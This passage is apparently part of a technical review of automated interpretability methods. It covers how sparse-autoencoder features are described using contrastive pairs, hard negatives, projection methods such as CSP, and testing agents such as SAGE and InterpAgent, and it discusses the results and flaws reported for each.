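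This speed depends on contrasts improving quickly near the boundary. Suppose instead that f(r) is r/2, so the error can always be up to half the distance. Each query then reduces the range of possible thresholds to a sixth of its length, by the formula of Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues for thresholds, compared with a half for membership queries alone. This saves about three fifths of the queries, but the number still grows in proportion to log(1/ε). We don't know which case better describes contrasts between texts, or whether features have even roughly flat boundaries.

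They also considered contrasts whose error is limited only on average, so an occasional one can be far off. The expected number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy stays of a similar order, but after any fixed number of queries there is still a small chance of a very large error. For half-spaces, the learner can't verify that its own error has become small enough.

### Pairs without labels

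*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* removes the labels from contrastive pairs. The learner receives an endless stream of pairs and knows that exactly one member of each is positive, but not which one. Every positive input eventually appears in some pair, while some negative inputs may never appear. The two inputs in a pair don't have to be similar.

Contrastive pairs that don't identify which text activates the feature can be less informative than positive examples. Suppose a feature responds either to Arabic script or to Greek script, and no text contains both. One activating text is enough to determine which script it responds to. But if every pair contains one Arabic text and one Greek text, every pair is consistent with both descriptions, and no learner can determine which is correct.

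Unlabelled pairs can be better than positive examples when the data contain errors. A learner can identify the class of descriptions "every input except s", with one description for each s, from positive examples without errors. But if one example may be wrong, a stream that lists every input once fits every description in the class, because under each description the only error is the appearance of s. The learner then can't tell which input is s.

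In the paired version, s is the only negative input, so every correct pair contains it. The learner counts how many pairs leave out each input it has seen and guesses the one with the lowest count. For example, suppose the exception is 3 and the first six pairs are

{3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}.

The pair {0, 4} is an error. Only this pair leaves out 3, whereas four pairs leave out 0, four leave out 4, and five leave out each of the others. If there are no more errors, the count for 3 stays at one and every other count keeps growing. The method works for any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

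The advantage comes from both repetition and the negative input. If the learner saw each labeled input only once, a single wrong label on s would again make all the descriptions look the same.

The paper gives an exact condition for learning from unlabelled pairs when no pair is wrong. It applies to countable classes in which every description covers some inputs but not all. The class must be identifiable from positive examples alone, so every description needs a tell-tale set. Any two descriptions, neither of which contains the other, must also share at least one input and together cover every input. If up to k pairs may be wrong and the learner knows k, two such descriptions must share at least 2k + 1 inputs. Each tell-tale set must also contain at least 2k + 1 inputs outside each smaller description.

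Our "bank" descriptions fail the condition even without errors. The two descriptions, "bank" anywhere and river text, share 20 snippets but together cover only 680 of the 10,000. A stream could pair riverside "bank" snippets with soup recipes, and loan snippets with canoe trips that don't mention a bank. Every pair would then have exactly one positive member under either description, so the learner couldn't tell the descriptions apart, though it could from positive examples alone.

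Unlabelled pairs are an extreme case for interpretability, because a researcher can run the network on both inputs and record the feature's value on each. The learner also knows both labels in the contrastive model of Mansouri and colleagues. For the feature in this example, the labels on one pair, a loan snippet and a canoe trip, settle the question.

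## Writing descriptions from matched activating and non-activating examples

A researcher who suspects that a feature responds to "bank" only in text about rivers can test this on a sentence about a bank loan. An automated system that describes thousands of features starts without a hypothesis, so it needs a general rule for finding useful non-activating inputs. Several systems look for hard negatives, which are inputs that closely resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature, and show them to the explainer alongside the activating examples. In image networks this has often improved the descriptions, although in one direct comparison random negatives worked better than similar ones. There is much less evidence for language models.

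### Finding hard negatives in a corpus

EleutherAI's *Delphi*, a software library for describing SAE features, can search for hard negatives by meaning. A small language model converts each snippet into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Delphi then picks the non-activating snippets whose embeddings are closest to those of the activating ones.

The other approach is to pick snippets on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this approach for scoring.

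These searches can find different snippets. For example, a feature might respond to "bank" only in text about rivers, while another feature with a similar direction responds to "bank" in text about money.

| Source of the negatives | Likely snippet | Descriptions it rules out | Descriptions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Soup recipe | Any text | "Bank" in river text; "bank" anywhere; river text |
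| Similar meaning | Canoe trip without "bank" | River text; any text | "Bank" in river text; "bank" anywhere |
| Similar feature | Bank loan | "Bank" anywhere; any text | "Bank" in river text; river text |

A search by meaning would probably miss the loan snippet, because a text about interest rates has little in common with one about herons. An explainer given the canoe trip but not the loan snippet could still describe the feature as "the word 'bank'", which is too broad.

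None of these negatives can show that a description is too narrow. For that, the explainer still needs a varied sample of activating snippets.

### Deleting labels that the negatives share

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, an early contrastive method. FALCON relies on CLIP, a network that embeds images and text in the same space, which makes it possible to measure how well a caption fits an image.

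According to *CoSy* (2024), FALCON collects the images that activate a feature most strongly, crops them to the regions that matter most, and uses CLIP to match the crops with captions from a large collection. The highest-scoring concepts in these captions become candidate labels. FALCON then extracts concepts from weakly activating images and removes those concepts from the candidate labels.

Bouanani and colleagues call this deletion brittle, because a list of labels can't express that a concept may be partly relevant. For the feature that activates on "bank" in river text, suppose the activating snippets yield the labels "bank", "river" and "heron". If the negatives are about canoe trips, the method deletes "river" and leaves "bank", which is too broad. If they are about loans, it deletes "bank" and leaves "river". Using both kinds of negative, which together identify the right description,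 deletes both labels and leaves only "heron".

Bouanani and colleagues also report that only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for a concise explanation. To cover more of the network, FALCON looks for groups of features that are active together. This requires a search over many combinations and thresholds that are sensitive to the network and dataset.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

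Bouanani and colleagues kept the comparison between similar images but replaced the deletion with a gradual adjustment. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), starts with the images that activate a unit most strongly. For each such image x⁺, it chooses as a contrast

x⁻ = the image most similar to x⁺ among all images with a(x) < μ.

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, and μ is its mean activation over the dataset. Similarity is the inner product of the images' CLIP embeddings. Because the threshold is the mean, a contrast image may still activate the unit a little.

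CSP uses the contrasts in two stages. In the first, a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, receives a grid of nine activating images and a grid of their nine contrasts. It is instructed to name three concepts, in at most four words each, that all the activating images share and the contrasts lack. In the second, CSP selects a label from a large pool, which can include these suggestions.

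To select a label, CSP removes some of what each activating image has in common with its contrast. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, scaled to length one, the adjusted embedding is

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻),

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The strength γ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the contrast's direction completely. CSP adds up the adjusted embeddings, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more strongly, and picks the label whose text embedding is most similar to the total.

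The neuron described earlier responds to cartons, but its top images show cats sitting in them. Suppose "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles, one of these images has the embedding 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat, and its contrast is a cat without a carton. At γ = 0, "cat" is the better label because it scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6. At γ = 0.5, the cat part falls to 0.4, so "carton" is the better label. At γ = 1, only the carton part is left.

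In real embeddings the two directions overlap slightly, so removing "cat" also removes a little of "carton". A contrast usually has other content too, so subtracting it can distort the result further. This is why Bouanani and colleagues made γ adjustable.

### What the contrasts improved

Bouanani and colleagues tested the first stage on 200 SAE features from a CLIP model, with three suggested labels for each. When the vision-language model saw contrasts, an average of 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when it saw only activating images. This is encouraging because repeated labels suggest that the model is describing what many features have in common, but a distinct label can still be wrong. The contrastive labels also predicted the features' values on real images significantly better for all but one of the vision-language models tested. The largest gain was over 18%.

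For the second stage, they labelled 200 units in each of four models: the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and two SAEs trained on CLIP. Each unit had 30 activating images and 30 contrasts. The table shows CSP's average results at γ = 1 with three pools of labels. One pool contained only the class names from a large image collection, and the other two added suggestions from the vision-language model.

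| Metric | What it measures | Class names only | Plus labels from activating images | Plus labels from activating images and contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion mean activation (DMA) | Average activation on images generated from the label, as a share of the unit's maximum | 40.9% | 43.9% | 45.0% |
| AUC | Chance that a generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
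| Simulation correlation score (SCS) | Correlation between the unit's activation on real images and how well the label fits them | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.257 |

Averaged over all labelling methods, labels written from activating images alone raised DMA by 8.01% relative to class names only, and labels written with contrasts raised it by 10.26%. Activating images alone therefore produced nearly four fifths of the gain achieved with contrasts. Contrastive labels beat those written without contrasts in 18 of 20 combinations of model and labelling method, mostly by less than two percentage points.

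Contrasts made more difference to the choice of label. CSP's DMA was on average 14.02% higher than that of SemanticLens, the method it extends, which uses only activating images. On ResNet-50, DMA rose steadily from 28.2% at γ = 0 to 34.4% at γ = 1. A simpler rule, which softened FALCON's deletion by penalising each label for its similarity to the contrasts, reached only 29.6%.

However, like the earlier test with riverside sentences, DMA can't show that a label is too narrow, so "cat in carton" could score as well as "carton". AUC has the same weakness. SCS is better at detecting what a label leaves out because it uses real images, including ones that activate the unit but don't fit the label. On SCS, CSP came second to Linear Explanations, a method that uses the whole range of activations instead of only the top images.

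The units were also the 200 with the highest mean activation in each model. The results may not apply to rarely active features, for which good contrasts could be easier or harder to find.

### Spider webs and elephant trees

One SAE feature in the experiment responded to spider webs. Nearly all the images that activated it most also contained a spider, and methods without contrasting images labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". Generated pictures of spiders barely activated it. With contrasting images of spiders and insects without webs, CSP labelled it "spider web", and generated pictures of spider webs activated it strongly.

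The fifth most strongly activating image showed a web with no spider, which is enough to rule out "spider" and "spider on a web" but not a broader label such as "small outdoor scene". The non-activating images rule out both "spider" and the broader label, so the two kinds of image together leave "spider web". SemanticLens missed this exception because it averages the embeddings of the top images, and one image has little effect on the average.

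Contrasting examples can correct an important mistake in a label and still raise its average score on an ordinary test set only slightly. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) calculate the score of a wrong label that often coincides with the true concept. If the unit detects the true concept with an F1 score of F, and the label and concept coincide at a rate c in both directions, the wrong label scores about c × F. With F = 0.9 and c = 0.95, the wrong label "spider" would score 0.855 and the correct label "spider web" 0.9.

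CSP can also remove too much, which Bouanani and colleagues call over-projection. Another feature responded to elephants, and methods without contrasts labelled it correctly. Its contrasts showed other animals in the same habitat. At γ = 1, CSP removed so much of what these animals shared with elephants that it labelled the feature "elephant tree", which is a plant. At γ = 0.5, it labelled the feature "African elephant".

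The negatives in this case correctly ruled out "animal" as too broad a description, since other animals don't activate the feature. But being an animal is still part of being an elephant. A negative example shows that the properties it shares with the activating examples are not sufficient to activate the feature, but CSP treats those shared properties as if they were irrelevant. In a version space, the same images would eliminate "animal" and keep "elephant".

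### Skin lesions

Over-projection was a bigger problem in a medical test. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 features of an SAE trained on a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 16 activating images and 16 contrasts for each feature, and GPT-5.2 suggested the labels. They had no suitable image generator for skin lesions, so SCS was the only metric.

The average similarity between activating images and contrasts was 0.96. For a single pair with this similarity, full projection leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original. Its direction depends on how the two images differ, whether or not the difference is relevant to the feature. With contrastive labels, CSP reached an SCS of 0.216 at γ = 1 and 0.253 at γ = 0.5. CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't use contrasts to choose a label, reached 0.229.

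Contrastive labels raised SCS by an average of 35.42% over the original pool, compared with 12.72% for labels from activating images alone. These averages need some caution because the original pool contained only eight diagnoses, which left a lot of room for improvement. The two versions of CSP started from low scores and gained 77% and 52%, while CLIP-Dissect gained 6%. The standard errors were also large, at more than two percentage points for each score.

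Some individual labels did become more useful. For one feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken. The contrasting examples were close-ups of the same kind, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

### Similar negatives and random negatives

Bouanani and colleagues showed that negatives similar to the positives can be better than none, but they did not report a comparison with random negatives. Meissen and colleagues compared similar and random negatives on synthetic faces, tissue slides and satellite images. A vision-language model wrote each description, and GPT-4.1 then used it to sort new images into activating and non-activating ones. The table gives average F1 scores in percent.

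| Negatives shown to the explainer | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Nearest by feature values | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |

Random negatives clearly helped on faces and satellite images. On tissue slides, the 0.6-point gain was smaller than the 0.9 points the experiment could reliably detect. Similar negatives always did worse than random ones, and with GPT-4.1 they did worse than using no negatives.

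This is surprising if similar negatives are supposed to be more informative. With GPT-4.1, both precision and recall fell on all three datasets, so the descriptions seem to have been wrong more often, not just narrower. The test might have missed the benefit of narrower descriptions because it didn't specifically include near misses, but such descriptions should still have had higher precision and lower recall.

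The way Meissen and colleagues found similar images may explain part of the result. They shifted an activating image's internal representation along the feature's direction until the feature's value was low enough to count as negative, then looked for the real image closest to it. As written, their rule doesn't require the feature to be inactive on that image, so some of the "negatives" may have activated the feature, which would mislead any explainer. CSP's selection rule excludes images above the mean, so it avoids the most severe cases of this problem.

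Meissen and colleagues' explanation is that real images rarely differ only in the relevant concept. Two similar satellite images may differ in season, cloud cover and land use, so an explainer that must name one difference can easily choose the wrong one. Random negatives are less likely to all differ from the activating images in the same misleading way. If 24 activating images all contain open water and 24 random images all lack it, few other descriptions fit.

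The layout of the images affected the score about as much as including random negatives did. For faces, putting activating and non-activating images in two separate grids scored 59.9%, compared with 56.1% for showing them one at a time. For satellite images, showing them one at a time scored higher, at 71.1% compared with 69.4%. Increasing the number of images from one to 24 raised the score for faces from 48.2% to 60.9%.

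In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra example images for an SAE feature, without a written description, and asked it to predict which of two new images would activate the feature more strongly. The two new images were similar overall but had very different feature values. Adding weakly activating examples to the strongly activating ones raised accuracy in all eight settings. The gain was about two percentage points on ImageNet, a general image collection, and between 3.9 and 6.9 points on collections of birds and cars.

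Weakly activating images were therefore most useful for fine distinctions between similar things. But we don't know how much of this benefit would carry over to a written description. Descriptions that the same model wrote from the strongly activating images gave less accurate results than the images themselves in every setting.

### Inactive examples in language-model prompts

The same approach is easy to apply to text. EleutherAI's library includes a contrastive explainer that puts activating snippets and hard negatives in one prompt. The example settings allow up to 15 activating snippets and five non-activating ones. The negatives are meant to stop the explainer from naming something that also occurs where the feature is inactive. EleutherAI gives no results for this explainer in the library's documentation, so we can't tell how much it helps.

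Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, used random inactive examples on a large scale. They studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o 50 text examples, half on which the feature's value was zero and half from the top tenth of its observed range.

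The descriptions still tended to be too broad. Of the 16,384 features, 288 had descriptions with an F1 score above 0.75, and about 7,500 had scores below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Recall was consistently higher than precision. Seventeen features received the same description, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which would fit a large share of radiology reports. Some of these features may have no simple pattern to describe, so the inactive examples weren't necessarily the problem. But 25 inactive examples were clearly not enough to prevent vague descriptions.

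A hand-written example in the prompt shows how a well-chosen negative example could help more than a random inactive token usually would. An imaginary feature is active on "IN" at the start of the heading "INDICATION" but inactive on the "in" in "pain", which suggests that the feature depends on the heading as well as the letters.

In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), GPT-4o also wrote descriptions from both top-activating and non-activating tokens. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but reconstructs several layers of a network at once. When GPT-4o used the descriptions to sort new tokens, it accepted 90% of the activating ones and rejected 91% of the non-activating ones. However, each feature is active on only about 1.3% of tokens on average. At these sorting rates, only about 12% of the tokens accepted for a feature with that frequency would activate it.

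Neither Bouzid and colleagues nor the crosscoder study compared these descriptions with ones written without the inactive examples. Bouzid and colleagues found that their sampling method was slightly better than spreading the examples over the whole activation range, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inactive examples. For now, the best evidence that inactive examples improve descriptions comes from work on images.

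### Starting from a known concept

Researchers can also use contrasts in the other direction, by choosing a concept and looking for the features that respond to it. This is useful for networks whose inputs people can't read. For example, Evo 2 is trained on DNA, and neither a biologist nor a language model could describe what a feature's top sequences have in common without further annotation.

Mukherjee, in a blog post on Evo 2, explains a procedure called contrastive feature search. To find features for coding regions, the parts of DNA that encode proteins, a researcher would do the following:

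1. Run the model on a stretch of, say, 100,000 bases and record the values of all 32,768 SAE features at each base.
2. Average these values over the coding regions, and separately over the non-coding regions.
3. Subtract the non-coding average from the coding average and keep the ten or so features with the largest differences.
4. Use F1 scores to check how well each of these features detects coding regions.

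The subtraction removes features that are active everywhere. In DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*, a feature for bacterial DNA may have one of the highest averages in the coding regions. Its average in the non-coding regions should be similar, so the difference is small.

But the subtraction can't remove other differences between the two groups. Coding regions usually contain more of the bases G and C, so a feature that responds to G and C would also show a large difference. To tell it apart from a feature for coding regions, the researcher would need non-coding DNA that is rich in G and C, which is a hard negative for the concept. The method can also miss a feature that responds to only one rare type of coding region. Such a feature adds little to the average and may never reach the top ten, even though a description of it would have to mention coding.

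Mukherjee suggests using the search on ordinary text too, for concepts such as spam or unsafe code. The search is quicker than describing every feature, but it finds only features for concepts the researcher has thought of.

### When a negative helps and when it misleads

A negative example is most informative when the explainer could not have predicted that it would be inactive. Suppose that, after seeing the riverside snippets, the explainer assigns a 50% probability that the feature responds to "bank" in river text, 30% to "bank" anywhere and 20% to any river text. An inactive soup recipe would leave these probabilities unchanged, because all three hypotheses predict it. An inactive snippet about a bank loan eliminates "bank" anywhere and raises the probability of "bank" in river text to 71%. An inactive snippet about a canoe trip instead eliminates any river text and raises it to 62.5%.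 Similarity to the activating snippets is only a rough guide to how informative a negative example will be. A second canoe snippet may be more similar to them than the loan snippet is, but it rules out nothing that the first canoe snippet didn't.

A pair of inputs is easiest to interpret if they differ in only one respect. For one bird feature that Gu and colleagues studied, the strongly and weakly activating images suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers. But it could also have been responding to the tail's pose, its prominence in the picture or whether the bird was in flight. More pairs would help only if these properties varied independently of the colour.

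Narrow exceptions can mislead even a careful explainer. For the "sta" feature that is inactive on "state", the closest non-activating examples might all be about state governments, and the explainer might conclude that the feature is inactive in political text. To find the correct description, "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'", the explainer would need an example of the feature activating on another "sta" word in political text, such as "statute".

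A badly placed threshold also produces misleading negatives. With a threshold at the mean, an image with a small, distant spider web might count as a negative for the spider-web feature. CSP would then subtract part of the concept it is meant to name.

Explainers usually aren't given the rule for choosing the negatives, so they lack the advantage described earlier. Under CSP's selection rule, every image more similar to x⁺ than the contrast image is activates the unit at or above the unit's mean activation. CSP's vision-language model receives only two grids and the instruction to compare them. Showing it a few of those closer images as well would be a simple way to pass on some of this information.

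Researchers can't select a contrasting pair that isn't in the corpus, whatever selection rule they use. A collection of bird photographs is unlikely to contain two of the same bird in the same pose, one with pale tail feathers and one with dark, so a researcher who needs that pair has to create it.

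## Testing descriptions with new inputs and interventions

Sentences are much easier to alter than photographs, so if a corpus doesn't contain two sentences that differ in only one respect, a researcher can write them and run the network on both. Several systems now automate this with an agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. The agent writes rival descriptions of a feature, writes sentences for which they predict different values, measures the feature's values on those sentences and revises the descriptions. Each sentence is a membership query, so the agent can learn a lot from a few well-chosen ones.

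### Changing one word at a time

Suppose a feature activates on the sentence "The river rose, so we moved away from the bank." All four of our usual descriptions fit this example. The agent can change one word and see whether the feature still activates.

| Edited sentence | Ruled out if it activates | Ruled out if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "The river rose, so we moved away from the edge." | "Bank" in river text; "bank" anywhere | River text; any text |
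| "The fees rose, so we moved away from the bank." | "Bank" in river text; river text | "Bank" anywhere; any text |

Together, the two results rule out all but one of the four descriptions. The position of the edit matters because most language models process text from left to right, so the feature's value at the word "bank" can depend only on that word and the words before it. Changing a later word would not affect that value.

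If neither edited sentence activates the feature, the remaining description is "bank" in river text. But replacing "river" with "fees" also changed the meaning of "bank", so the agent should add a fifth description, "bank" when it means the side of a river. It can test this with "The river rose, so we moved our savings out of the bank." If the feature activates, it doesn't depend on the riverside meaning. If the feature stays inactive, the description "bank" in river text is too broad.

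The result can also fall between the two outcomes. If an edit lowers the feature's activation from 10 to 1, the word clearly matters, but whether the edited sentence counts as activating depends on the threshold.

### The 2-4-6 task

Agents often write only sentences that they expect to activate the feature. A well-known experiment on human reasoning shows what this can miss. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. Wason told them that each one fitted, so they confidently announced their guess. The actual rule was "increasing numbers", and only 6 of the 29 students announced it on their first attempt.

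A triple such as 1, 2, 7 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but follows the true one. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) called the students' approach of testing cases that fit their hypothesis a positive test strategy. They argued that this is often a sensible way to look for errors, but that it failed here because every triple that fit the students' hypotheses also fit the true rule.

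The fifty riverside sentences in the earlier example failed for the same reason. The description was too narrow, and the feature responds to everything that fits it. If a description is too broad, only a sentence that fits it can reveal the error.

Positive tests also find errors efficiently when a feature is rare and the description covers about the right number of inputs. Suppose a description covers 200 of our 10,000 snippets and the feature activates on 200, but only 150 are in both groups. A random snippet that fits the description has a 25% chance of revealing an error. For a random snippet that doesn't fit, the chance is about 0.5%, since only 50 of those 9,800 activate the feature.

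Most features are rare, so positive tests are a reasonable place to start. But descriptions written from the snippets that activate a feature most strongly are often too narrow. Positive tests can't detect this, so an agent also needs to test inputs just outside its description, such as a sentence about a bank loan.

### SAGE

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that follows this loop for SAE features. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest snippets and writes four possible descriptions. For each description, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the description is right, and the system measures the feature's value on that sentence. GPT-5 can then accept the description, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different sentence. At the end, it combines the accepted descriptions, so a feature that responds to several things can have a description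 with several parts.

Most of these are positive tests, though the instructions ask for at least one hypothesis about what should not activate the feature, and a final review can request more such tests.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the usual single-step method on 120 features from three language models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same ten snippets for each feature. Sentences written from SAGE's descriptions pushed the feature above half its highest value in the ten snippets 59% of the time, compared with 30% for the single-step method. These figures are averages over the 12 combinations of model and layer. The average simulation score on unseen text was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the single-step method.

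SAGE's larger gain is on a measure very close to what it checks as it works, and that measure can't show that a description is too narrow. The simulation score is better evidence because the unseen texts included medium and weak activations. The score improved in 11 of the 12 combinations and was unchanged in the other.

In one case, the baseline described a feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". These were positive tests, which work best when a description is too broad, as this one was.

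Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which programmers use to stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature stayed inactive. The test was useful because a description limited to code would have been too narrow if the sentence had activated the feature.

### InterpAgent

InterpAgent, the system presented in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), routinely includes negative tests. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two groups of texts. It then revises the description up to four times to address the weakest results.

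They compared the four revisions with the initial description, which the same language model wrote in one step. The table shows how often each description ranked first.

| Language model | Features | Initial description ranked first | One of the four revisions ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
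| Random ranking | – | 20% | 80% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked four revisions against one initial description, so a revision would come first 80% of the time even if the ranking were random. Gemini's result is almost exactly at that level, and Claude's is only two features above it. With GPT-4o mini, the initial description came first more often than chance would predict. These results give little support to their conclusion that revision consistently beats the initial description. Comparing the initial description directly with the final revision would be more informative.

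The ranking also depends heavily on which texts the system writes. One feature's initial description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions correctly added that the text was informal French. Two of these revisions mean almost the same thing. The texts that should have activated the feature had values 2.24 standard deviations higher than the other texts for the first revision, but 0.72 standard deviations lower for the second. With only 24 texts per description, a good description can fail because of poor test sentences.

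### An agent that matched the standard method

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent a wider set of tools and compared it with EleutherAI's Delphi. They first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 Gemma 2 2B features by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Of these, seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the model's next word, two were wrong and three were hard to read.

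Their agent could sample snippets from the whole activation range, write positive and negative tests, change one element of a sentence, and look for inputs that contradicted its current description. It could also amplify the feature and score its own descriptions. Human experts described the same features with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and did the scoring. The table gives average scores for 27 features.

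| Describer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent was part of the problem. It forgot early findings during long runs, and sometimes replaced a correct description with a worse one. On one feature, it reworded its description 45 times in a row without running another test, for a gain of two percentage points. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's, because those scored well.

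But the agent's faults can't explain why the human experts scored so badly. In at least some cases, the scoring was at fault. For one feature, Delphi's description, the phrase "so far", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

The experts' description covers everything Delphi's does, so a scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many activating snippets with the experts' description. If the test had equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets, Delphi's score means the scorer accepted at least 95% of the activating ones. For the experts' description to score 59% when applied correctly, more than three quarters of the non-activating snippets would have to contain "thus far" or "to date". The scorer much more likely misapplied the longer description.

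Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description, though they call their evidence weak. The best scores did fall from 92% for features dominated by a single token to 77% for the most diffuse ones. But a ceiling would not explain why human experts scored so far below the automated methods, averaging only 70% even on the features dominated by one token.

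The study therefore shows that the benefit of testing with new inputs may not appear in these scores, and that an agent rewarded for the scores may stop testing. It doesn't show that such testing is useless. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask people to apply all three sets of descriptions to the same near misses and repeat the experiment with a stronger agent.

### Training an explainer on activations

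An agent has to run its tests again for every feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) instead uses test results to train a model that describes a feature in one step. The model receives the feature's direction and first learns to imitate descriptions from Neuronpedia. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts.

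Training makes the model more likely to produce the best candidate description and less likely to produce a plausible but lower-scoring one. After two rounds of training, He and colleagues tested the model on 300 unseen features in each of six settings. Texts written from its descriptions strongly activated the feature more often than texts written from any other method's descriptions, including those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lead over the best alternative ranged from 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points.

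In one of two cases with large corrections, Neuronpedia described a feature as coding syntax related to web development, but a sentence about an HTML template didn't activate it. SAEExplainer described the same feature as references to the Dart programming language and several of its components. A sentence full of those terms produced an activation of 135.5, compared with the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded, 80.6.

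GPT-5 described the other feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. SAEExplainer described it as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles of this kind activated it at 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum. He et al. call GPT-5's description a false abstraction, but it may just have been far too broad, since "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s".

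Neither case shows what separates inputs that activate the feature from inputs that don't. The Dart sentence contains so many related terms that we can't tell which of them matter. For the other feature, we would want to test "hates" outside a film title, as in "She hates Mondays", and a film title without "Hates".

The training reward has the same weakness as the tests Wason's students chose. It never penalises a description for leaving out inputs that activate the feature, and only one of the four texts has to activate the feature strongly. One feature's description changed from naval ships and their specifications to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy. All the texts written from the final description activated the feature, but this doesn't show whether texts about American ships would activate it too. He et al. acknowledge that rewarding maximum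 activation tends to narrow a description's meaning.

The automated negative tests of SAEExplainer are easy because they use sentences meant to be completely unrelated to the description. A small human study is more convincing. Three people used each description to choose between a text that activated the feature and a similar text that didn't. They chose correctly for an average of 43.7 out of 50 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

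### Problems with written inputs

A text that activates a feature very strongly may be a poor guide to the feature's usual activity. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) describes a language model trained to write texts that match a given direction inside another network. With eight attempts per feature, its texts activated 89% of 512 SAE features. For about 30% of them, a text activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

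These texts nevertheless led to worse descriptions. A scorer using descriptions based on them recognised only 38% of unseen activating passages, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus text. It was better at rejecting non-activating passages with the descriptions based on the written texts, so those descriptions were too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the written texts were too similar to each other, although a more varied selection still led to worse descriptions than corpus text.

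A text written to match a feature's description can also fail to activate the feature. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 attempts worked. This happened for only 0.1% of features about topics, but for 29% of features related to lists and tables. A short sentence may not reproduce the layout or long context that these features need.

Editing a real activating snippet reduces this risk because most of the context stays the same. If the feature stops activating after the edit, the agent can try a harmless change of similar size, such as replacing "moved" with "walked", to check whether any edit would have the same effect. InterpAgent's inconsistent results suggest that using several different sentences for each test would also help.

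### What a feature causes

All of these tests check which inputs activate a feature. Researchers can also study what the feature does by steering the network, which requires no activating examples. They add a multiple of the feature's direction dᵢ to the network's internal state and see how the output changes.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature they interpreted as Spanish language and culture. The model normally continued "Hello, my name is" with "Michael" and a mention of the University of Iowa. With the feature amplified, it wrote "Carlos" and mentioned the University of Costa Rica. This is good evidence about the feature's effect on the output, but a feature that activated only on one Spanish word could have the same effect.

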